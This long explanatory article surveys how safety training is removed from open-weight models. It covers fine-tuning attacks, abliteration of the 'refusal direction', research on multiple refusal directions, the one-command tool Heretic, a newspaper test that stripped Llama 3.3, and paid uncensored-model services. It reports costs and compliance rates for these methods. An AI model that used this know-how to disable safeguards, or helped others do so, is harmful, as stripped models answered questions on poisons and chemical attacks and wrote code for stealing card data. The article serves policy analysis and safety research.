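# The spread of techniques for removing safety training from open-weight AI models

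## Open weights, safety training and the argument at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are well-known families of open-weight models. Before release, developers usually give such models safety training, a late stage of training that teaches them to decline harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers and others have published several ways of undoing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. A stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusal someone has deliberately removed. People who share or sell one often advertise it as "uncensored". Much of the dispute over open release is about how far a developer may rely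 on safety training once other people have the weights.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A large model has billions of weights, and together they determine how it turns a request into an answer. A developer that "releases the weights" publishes files containing these numbers, and anyone with sufficient hardware can run the model. Most releases leave out the training data and the training code, which is why specialists distinguish open-weight models from fully open-source ones.

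A model gets its weights through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and whenever its prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained in how to treat its users.

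Post-training comes next and needs much less computation. Developers give the model examples of good answers, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they do not. Safety training is part of this stage. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to refuse, or decline to answer, certain unsafe requests. Researchers usually measure the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers rather than refuses.

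Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A developer might train a general model further on radiological images to improve how it reads scans. The examples determine what changes, and nothing in the weights restricts which examples can be used. Anyone who has the weights can therefore train the model further in ways the original developer would never have chosen.

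Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, as Casper and colleagues note, so a model normally learns to refuse only after it has learned the material it is supposed to withhold. Safety training addresses whether the model will give dangerous knowledge to someone who means harm, not whether it has that knowledge. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center on a benchmark of terrorist misuse, treats these as separate questions.

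### Closed models and downloaded ones

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car without permission to examine the engine. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and change the model for everyone at once.

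Casper and colleagues describe two cases involving OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. At the time of the paper, that model had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a public site where people upload and download models. OpenAI could have taken down its own page, but this would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

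Governments can also take a closed model out of service. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that Washington pulled Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 in June 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that this was possible because the model ran in one place under one operator.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional". A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Fixes are also harder to distribute, because the host of a closed model can roll one out to every user, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to switch to it.

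This permanence attracts many users. An organisation that holds the weights can keep a system running after the developer loses interest or changes its terms, and it can keep sensitive data on its own premises. Researchers can examine the inside of the model, which an API does not allow. Tse and colleagues list these benefits at length before the risks, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. The independence that a hospital or a small state wants is largely the same property as the loss of control that worries a regulator.

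### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A model is only one component of most AI products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Protections can be built into the model or the surrounding system, and their location determines which of them remain when the model's weights are released.

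A model-level safeguard is part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the safeguard. The standard example is trained refusal. A system-level safeguard is separate from the model, and whoever runs the model has to operate it. A typical one is a filter, a program that reads each request or answer and blocks those it classes as harmful.

A user who holds the weights can switch off the filter by running the model without it. This takes no skill in machine learning, because the filter was never part of the model. A developer may well supply a filter with an open release, and Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable but trivial to disable. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the point for corporate users in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026): once others hold the weights,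 safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". A bank that installs its own filter and leaves it on still gets the protection. But for a user who does not want a filter, the only obstacle left is whatever the developer built into the weights.

### Removal and jailbreaks

In the technical literature, a jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden answers, though news reports often use the word for any way of getting them. The user might present a dangerous request as fiction, or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the model will still refuse the next person who asks the same thing plainly. Closed and open-weight models are both vulnerable, but the provider of a closed model can patch a jailbreak once it learns of it, by training the model further or adjusting the filters.

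Removing safety training changes the model's weights. The altered model answers plainly worded requests that the original would have declined, and anyone who receives a copy of it also receives the change. The two main methods are fine-tuning, described above, and one that uses what researchers call the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that largely determines whether it refuses. Editing the weights to suppress that pattern, without any further training, is popularly called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

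The two kinds of attack overlap a little in practice. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. But the provider still runs the altered model and can delete it or restrict the service. Tse and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens refusal, so a company may unintentionally end up with a less guarded model than it downloaded. The term "stripped model" covers only models whose safety training was removed deliberately.

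### The argument

Many researchers and officials have drawn a general conclusion from this about how useful safety training can be in an open release. They seldom state their full reasoning, which rests on five premises.

1. *Refusal can be removed cheaply while most ability remains.* Both halves are necessary. If removal cost as much as training a new model, few people could afford it, and if it wrecked the model, nobody would want the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises the research as showing that safety behaviour installed by fine-tuning is "shallow and cheaply reversible" when the weights are available.

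2. *The methods work on later models.* An attack on a model from 2023 is of mainly historical interest if developers have since learned to prevent it. The premise is that they have not, and that a technique published for one generation carries over to the next with modest adaptation. *Guardrails Under Test* treats the matter as publicly unsettled for the newest and largest releases.

3. *Neither methods nor copies can be recalled.* The methods are in papers and public software. The copies are on hubs and private disks, and many exist as redistributions: versions of a stripped model that somebody else has repackaged, usually compressed to run on ordinary hardware. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier *International AI Safety Report* on public weights in general: "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". One competent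 person can do the stripping, and others need only download the result.

4. *Stripped models add to harm.* The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what search engines, books and other available models already allow. A stripped model that repeats what a library holds may be distasteful and still add almost nothing. Tse and colleagues accept this standard, and complain that most current evaluations do not measure against such a baseline systematically.

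5. *No model-level safeguard withstands modification.* This covers trained refusal and anything else a developer might build into the weights. Researchers speak of tamper resistance, the degree to which a model-level safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. One candidate for greater resistance is data filtering, which means leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues propose it as a safeguard of exactly the kind that this premise rules out.

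The conclusion is that safety training cannot justify an open release. Suppose a developer reasons that its model could give serious help to someone building a weapon, but that it may publish the weights because it has trained the model to refuse such requests. If refusal can be removed cheaply, that training offers little protection against the people it was meant to stop. The developer might reply that newer training is stronger, that it will correct the problem after release, or that a better safeguard in the weights can take over. The claims about later models, recall and tamper resistance are meant to rebut these replies. The argument also needs the claim about harm, because if safety training prevented no harm, its removal would matter little even if the other claims were true.

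The premise about every model-level safeguard also claims more than the argument needs, because the failure of trained refusal is enough to show that safety training fails. Whether the premise holds depends on what it means to "withstand" modification. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the only practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. This grants the premise if a safeguard must resist any amount of fine-tuning. If it only has to make removal difficult, their view leaves open how much effort removal must take, and for whom, before a developer can reasonably rely on the safeguard.

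The conclusion is also not a case for banning open weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, which makes most of the argument forcefully, explicitly says that it is not a case against publishing weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that released weights cannot be withdrawn. He still rejected a ban and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

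A developer can accept the conclusion and still publish a model if its reasons don't depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two such reasons, one about what the model can do and the other about what it adds to existing open models. Before release, the company adversarially fine-tuned its own model to find out whether an attacker could raise it to the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability in biological and chemical or cyber risk, and reported that the altered model stayed below that threshold. It also compared the model's biological abilities with those of existing open models, and reported that on most of the tests at least one of those models scored at or near the same level.

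## Why small changes can remove refusal

The argument's first premise is that someone can cheaply remove a model's refusal and still have a capable model. Most of the evidence for it goes back to three studies from 2023 and 2024, two of which used fine-tuning and one of which edited the weights directly. The models they tested are now old, and whether the methods work on current releases falls under the second premise. But researchers still discuss cost and mechanism in the terms these studies set, even though later work has considerably complicated the account of the mechanism.

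### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied what happens to safety training when someone trains the model further. They collected 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their main figure is the share of answers that received a 5. This is stricter than a compliance rate because it excludes partly compliant answers graded 3 or 4.

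The smallest Llama 2 chat model, with seven billion parameters, started at 0.3%. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the figure to 50%, and 100 examples raised it to 80%. None of the test requests appeared among the training examples, so the model had become generally willing to answer harmful requests rather than memorising a few forbidden answers. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. Ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, raised its figure from 1.8% to 88.8%. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train in the behaviour that these few removed, and Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training at the time made only "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

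Even ten examples that contained nothing toxic, and that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, raised the rate to as much as 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for the Llama model. The team then fine-tuned on three ordinary public datasets of the kind a well-meaning company might use. The Llama model's rate rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested on two of the three, and its rate rose from about 5% to 24% and 32%. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. The paper offers two possible causes but does not choose between them. The model may lose its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be more helpful may work directly against training it to refuse. Refusal weakened when nobody was trying to weaken it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training is deeply embedded.

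Fine-tuning can also remove most refusals from a model much larger than seven billion parameters. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) altered the 70-billion-parameter version, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used LoRA, a common and efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The work cost less than $200 and used one graphics processor. On the team's own set of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 95%, while the altered one refused five questions, or 0.6%. The altered model also refused five of the 520 harmful instructions in a public set, about 1%. When the researchers added copyright questions, which their training data had not covered, the overall refusal rate was 1.9%.

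With a simple jailbreak, the unaltered Llama 2 chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of requests, while the altered 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models refused none.

Lermen and colleagues also tested whether the change had weakened the model's general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, the large model's score went from 62% to 63%. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, it went from 82% to 83%. These results support both halves of the premise for this model, but the team counted refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", with a human reader checking the results on their own question set. An answer without such a phrase counted as compliance even if it would have been useless to a criminal.

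### Refusal as a direction

The third founding result came from research into the inner workings of models. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In the small and medium-sized models that researchers usually study, each list has a few thousand entries. A list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Earlier work had found directions that correspond to the sentiment of a text, its language, or whether a statement is true. Moving the activations along such a direction often changes the model's output accordingly.

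Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that the activations produced by harmful and harmless requests differ along a consistent direction. To test whether this direction causes refusal, they erased it from the models' activations, and the models largely stopped refusing a public set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction was therefore both necessary for refusal and sufficient to produce it. This held in all 13 chat models tested, which came from five families, ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and had received two different kinds of safety training.

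Abliteration permanently edits a model's weights, which has the same effect as erasing the refusal direction while the model runs. Unlike fine-tuning, it needs no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with the maximum of $200 that Lermen and colleagues had reported a year earlier.

The edit worked better on some models than on others. On a second benchmark of 159 harmful tasks, the edited Qwen models from Alibaba complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when they ran with Meta's default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before every conversation, but with 61% to 80% when they ran without it. Some of Llama 2's remaining refusals therefore depended on the system prompt, which anyone running a downloaded model can change or leave out, just as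 they can leave out filters.

Recognising a harmful request can involve much of the network, because it requires interpreting the request and relating it to learned knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law or computer security. But if the result affects the answer only through one direction, refusal is fragile, because suppressing that direction disables it and leaves the several thousand other dimensions working as before. That would explain why so much of the model's ability survives. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose or fell by no more than 1.5 points.

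The same signal may also be involved in some jailbreaks. In one small Qwen model, the team found that a meaningless string of characters that worked as a jailbreak strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. They tested only one jailbreak string on one model, and they do not generalise from the result. They call their central finding an existence proof, warn that larger or later models may differ, and say that nobody knows what the direction means. It could represent "harm" or "danger", with refusal as the consequence.

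### The first words of an answer

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the odds of the first few tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues this based on the base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2 models. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. On this account, a safety-trained model has learned to begin with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows naturally from that opening. If the answer opens in any other way, the training does little to stop the model from answering.

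On this view, the small numbers in the fine-tuning experiments are less surprising, because fine-tuning only has to change how answers begin, rather than undo a tendency that runs through the whole answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how the effect of safety training fades over the course of an answer, using the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. It compared how strongly two methods reduced the likelihood of each token: a standard one and one that presents the safety examples in stages. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the staged method reduced the likelihood of unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly. The shallowness of safety training therefore seems to result from how developers usually train, and they can change it to some degree. The gain appeared against attacks that supply the opening words of the answer, which is a much weaker test than letting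 the attacker retrain the model.

The shallow account and the refusal direction are compatible. Arditi and colleagues looked for their direction in the model's state between the request and the answer, which is when the model settles on its opening words. Under both accounts, the model can still recognise what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of this recognition become more distinct as a harmful answer grows longer, although they show clearly only when the researchers insert one of the special markers that normally open the model's turn. A model halfway through a dangerous answer can thus still hold the information that the answer is dangerous, even though it has little influence on the next word.

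### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that a model has only one refusal direction. They ran an automated search for any direction with the right effects in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, whereas Arditi and colleagues had compared average activations. In every model tested, they found "cones" of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all directions obtained by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts, so each cone contains infinitely many directions that control refusal. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions.

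The basic directions in a cone are at right angles to one another, but they don't always work separately. When the researchers suppressed one of two such directions, the other also grew weaker in the model's later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter standard, counting two directions as independent only if suppressing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard, at least approximately. The researchers acknowledge that their search used the same target answers each time, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other parts of the model may affect refusal in ways they did not detect.

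The several independent mechanisms behind refusal are poor backups for one another. When Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction in 13 models, refusal stopped working. Each additional direction that can switch refusal off by itself is another weak point. There is still some redundancy. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found were less effective individually, and in the smallest Gemma 2 model the first of them overcame refusal for only about a third of test requests. Suppressing several at once worked better than suppressing the original single direction.

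In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some were about safety, while others concerned questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or harmless requests that the model declined by mistake. The 11 kinds had clearly different directions, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet Joad and colleagues describe them as one shared control knob, because pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

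Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed refusal broadly across categories and models.

Training experiments also suggest that a shared control governs refusal across different categories of harmful request. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, trained models to comply with one category at a time. The models then complied almost as readily in the other categories, where their responses averaged about 4.6 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. The main exception was a model trained only on privacy violations.

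These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in the models they tried. The later studies are compatible with that result, but they show that this direction is not the only one and does not capture all of refusal's internal structure. A safeguard that protects or monitors a single direction therefore leaves the others open to attack. Spreading refusal over more directions would help only if the remaining directions could still produce refusal when one was removed, and the pooled direction of Joad and colleagues suggests that in current models a single edit can still affect most of them.

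### Willingness, knowledge and competence

A compliance rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it has the knowledge and skill to answer them correctly. Removing refusal improves neither. Abliteration adds no information, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers adds at most what those answers contain. If a model never learned a method for making a toxin, it will answer a question about the method after refusal is removed, but the answer will be wrong. Teaching it the method is a larger task than removing refusal and requires the right training material.

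A model can still recognise that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing such requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. Jailbreaks could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Kabir and Tiganj examined whether this also holds when somebody changes the weights. They removed the safety training from Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) in three ways: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and abliteration. All the resulting models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness, but their losses on ordinary tests varied widely. The table gives percentage scores on HellaSwag and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science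 questions.

| Version | Qwen, ARC-Challenge | Qwen, HellaSwag | Llama, ARC-Challenge | Llama, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.5 | 65.7 | 51.8 | 71.7 |
| Abliteration | 45.2 | 65.3 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 71.7 | 48.6 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 37.6 | 57.4 | 32.5 | 49.5 |

Abliteration barely lowered scores on these tests, whereas fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's score by about a third. Lermen and colleagues had fine-tuned a much larger Llama model with no measurable loss. The two studies used different training methods, data and sizes of model, so it is unclear which factor caused the difference. Kabir and Tiganj did observe that their fine-tuned models became more harmful but less capable as training went on. The second half of the premise, that most ability remains, therefore depends on the method. An attacker can choose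 a method that preserves ability, but not every stripped model will be made that way.

The three methods also affected harm recognition differently. When asked whether a request broke safety policy, the reinforcement-trained models answered much as the original models did, but they complied when given the same request directly. The fine-tuned models had largely lost this ability to recognize violations. After abliteration, it was nearly intact in Llama but weaker in Qwen.

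Kabir and Tiganj then asked each model to reflect on safety before answering. Harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in the reinforcement-trained Qwen model, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the fine-tuned one. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning destroys a model's judgement about safety, while reinforcement learning leaves it usable. The Llama results fit that reading poorly, because harmfulness fell by similar amounts in both models, from 4.9 to 2.5 in the fine-tuned one and from 5.0 to 2.7 in the reinforcement-trained one.

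They also found failures of competence in the reinforcement-trained models, which claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing and made up information about things that do not exist. Further training reduced these false claims without bringing refusal back. A test that records only whether a model complies with a request would count such answers as complete successes.

To separate answering from answering correctly, a researcher needs questions with known answers, and harmful requests seldom have them. Few people are qualified to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around the difficulty. They made models treat harmless subjects as forbidden, so that the models refused school mathematics or multiple-choice biology questions. Then they broke the refusals with eight kinds of attack,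 fine-tuning among them, and marked the answers. They scored two things separately: how often the model answered at all, and how often the answers it gave were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the answers given after the attack) ÷ original accuracy

Suppose a model used to solve 80% of the problems, and after an attack it solves 40% of those it answers. The tax is then 50%, even if the attack overcame every refusal.

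Some attacks that reliably got past refusal reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, while others reduced it by almost nothing. The largest losses came from attacks that substantially rewrite the request, for example by wrapping it in an elaborate story, because the model then has to find the actual problem in the rewritten text. This suggests that overcoming refusal does not in itself damage competence, and that models stripped of safety training should avoid the largest losses because their users can ask plainly.

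An artificial ban on arithmetic may be easier to lift cleanly than real safety training. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and also reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs and similar subjects, so that the problems triggered a model's existing safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a later study of prompt attacks on closed models, found that the loss of capability, or "jailbreak tax", shrinks as models become more capable, at least across five of Anthropic's Claude models on harmless biology questions. Neither study measured competence at a real harmful project, which takes more than answering exam questions correctly.

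### Side effects of removal

A model can score almost as well as before on general tests and still lose more on others. In the study by Arditi and colleagues, abliteration consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The pattern was stronger in an informal 2026 test, where a widely downloaded stripped model with 27 billion parameters lost less than one point on MMLU but about six or seven on TruthfulQA, depending on the scoring.

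Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse, and this may explain the lower scores. The edit may instead make a model more agreeable and so more willing to endorse common beliefs. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but part of the loss probably comes from imprecise editing. In the seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues compared, suppressing the direction found by the original approach lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while suppressing the directions found by their own search lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

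The most detailed study of side effects so far, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), tested models on a harmless task, deciding each week whether shares in 60 Polish companies would rise or fall. It compared the original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (30 billion) over 18 weeks and 21,600 decisions, giving both versions of each model identical evidence. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions must be a side effect of the edit.

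Both abliterated models predicted a market rise more often than their originals, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points and Qwen by 7.4. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, and the difference persisted in weeks when the market fell. Both edited models also explained their decisions at greater length and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by only 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If the edit had simply made the models less inhibited, one would expect both to become more confident. No version showed any skill at predicting the market, and nearly all the answers still followed the required format, so general deterioration is unlikely to explain the changes.

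The draft, by one independent researcher, covers one task in one language over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. Both edited models came from the same uploader, whose method is not fully public. The optimism may also reflect general positivity and have little to do with money. Still, the result is evidence against the commonly advertised claim that abliteration removes refusal and changes nothing else. A company that uses an abliterated model to make decisions cannot assume it will decide as the original would.

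Fafuła also nearly published two wrong results. In a pilot, he compared two copies compressed with different tools, and he could not reproduce the main finding with uncompressed versions. Later he found that the abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a user's text before the model reads it, and that this had garbled his instructions, so he repeated the run. Someone who downloads a stripped model also gets anything else the uploader changed or failed to update, so tests of a carefully made laboratory version may not apply to that copy.

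## How the techniques moved from research papers to public tools

The argument's second premise is that methods for removing refusal keep working on later models. There is less evidence for this than for the methods becoming easier to use. Since 2023, the skill needed has fallen from that of a practised hobbyist to almost none. This seems to support the premise, but easier software could also just mean that more people remove refusal from the same old models.

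### Hobbyists, papers and write-ups

Hobbyists were already making uncensored models when the academic papers appeared. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 new ones on Hugging Face in April 2023, six months before Qi and colleagues published their fine-tuning experiments, and 872 in March 2025. Some makers trained a model on harmful material to make it more forthcoming. Others deleted the refusals from ordinary example conversations and trained on the rest. In one case that the researchers traced, the maker started with a base model that had no safety training and never taught it to refuse. To a user, such a model looks much like one whose safety training was removed.

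The count therefore includes untouched base models as well as stripped models, and one of the base models, Mistral 7B, had over 19 million downloads. Lin and colleagues also could not run most of the models they counted. Their software classified models as uncensored based on their descriptions, parent models and training data, and all 84 models in a random sample they checked were uncensored. The growth is probably real, but the totals are a poor guide to how much safety training people had removed.

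Retraining a model to remove its safeguards took some knowledge of training software, a suitable set of examples and a reasonably powerful machine, but the know-how was spreading. Lin and colleagues found retraining scripts on hosting platforms and saw experienced users giving newcomers detailed instructions on underground forums.

The October 2023 fine-tuning papers by Qi and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues mostly measured something hobbyists could already do. The June 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues gave hobbyists a new method, which popular write-ups explained that year under the name abliteration.

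10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models on Hugging Face and the applications that use them, reports that removing safety training still required a working knowledge of a language model's internals until November 2025. By then the survey had found roughly 640 accounts that had published at least one original stripped model, a small community on a site that already held some 700,000 language models in mid-2024.

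### Heretic

In November 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a public program that automates abliteration. 10a Labs says it reduced the process to a single command. The process can take as little as a few minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by WXXI News.

People started using Heretic as soon as it was released. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the new models stripped of safety training that month. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 54%. By early March, more than 1,055 producers had published stripped models. The number of new producers rose from about 29 a month before the release to about 90 a month after it, and monthly output nearly quadrupled. Heretic's users were also more likely to keep publishing.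 About 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

Heretic accounts for only part of this. Producers made nearly half of the new stripped models in early 2026 by other means, and they had more open models to work on than in 2024. One producer had been removing refusal by fine-tuning since January 2024, nearly two years before Heretic existed.

Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, told NPR that removing a model's safety training had been work for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the several hundred people who had already produced such models, most of whom presumably did not have that job. The second is plausible for small models. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries had between three and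 eight billion parameters, the range that runs most easily on laptops and consumer graphics cards, but a $400 laptop cannot hold a model a hundred times that size.

Weidmann defended the tool to NPR, saying that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use comes with their being tools. He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what a model may discuss.

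### The Financial Times test

In May 2026, a few weeks after members of Congress attended a demonstration of abliterated models, the Financial Times tested Heretic. Its reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper's account, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, also describes tests with Alice. In those tests, a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

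The reporters' test is good evidence that removing safety training takes little skill, because journalists are not machine-learning engineers and they did it quickly. It is weaker evidence about later models, because Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024 and was well over a year old by then. The reporters did not publish a compliance rate, so the test does not establish how much of the model's refusal behavior they removed. They also did not report whether its answers were correct.

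Google replied that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. In its published reply, Google did not dispute the result or suggest that a newer Gemma would resist the technique. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them. Neither company claimed that its safeguards survive after release.

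Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, that others had downloaded those models 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Nobody has independently confirmed any of these figures.

In its survey, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models made by all methods between January 2024 and early March 2026. Weidmann's figure of more than 3,500 for Heretic alone by May means that output rose very steeply in the spring, that Weidmann was counting something broader, such as repackaged copies, or that the survey missed a great many models. Download counts can also exceed the number of people downloading, since one person or automated system can fetch the same file repeatedly.

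The Gemma 4 claim matters most for the second premise because it concerns a model that was new at the time. Fafuła tested an abliterated Gemma 4 from an outside uploader in July 2026, which partly supports the claim by showing that altered versions were in circulation by then. But Weidmann's word is the only evidence for the 90-minute figure and for whatever he meant by "removed".

### Stripped models as a paid service

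Heretic users still needed a computer that could run the modified model. A hosted service removes that requirement because the company runs the model on its own machines.

The best-known example, Abliteration.ai, is a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025 that drew press attention in September 2026. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use its service through a browser or an API. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company's latest product is an edited version of GLM-5.3 that went on sale on 31 August, only weeks after Z.AI released the original. If it works as advertised, it is a commercial product made by removing safety training from a current model.

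The company says the edit changes only the model's refusal behavior. Fafuła's results on Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are a reason to doubt that this is true in general, and nobody appears to have tested this model independently.

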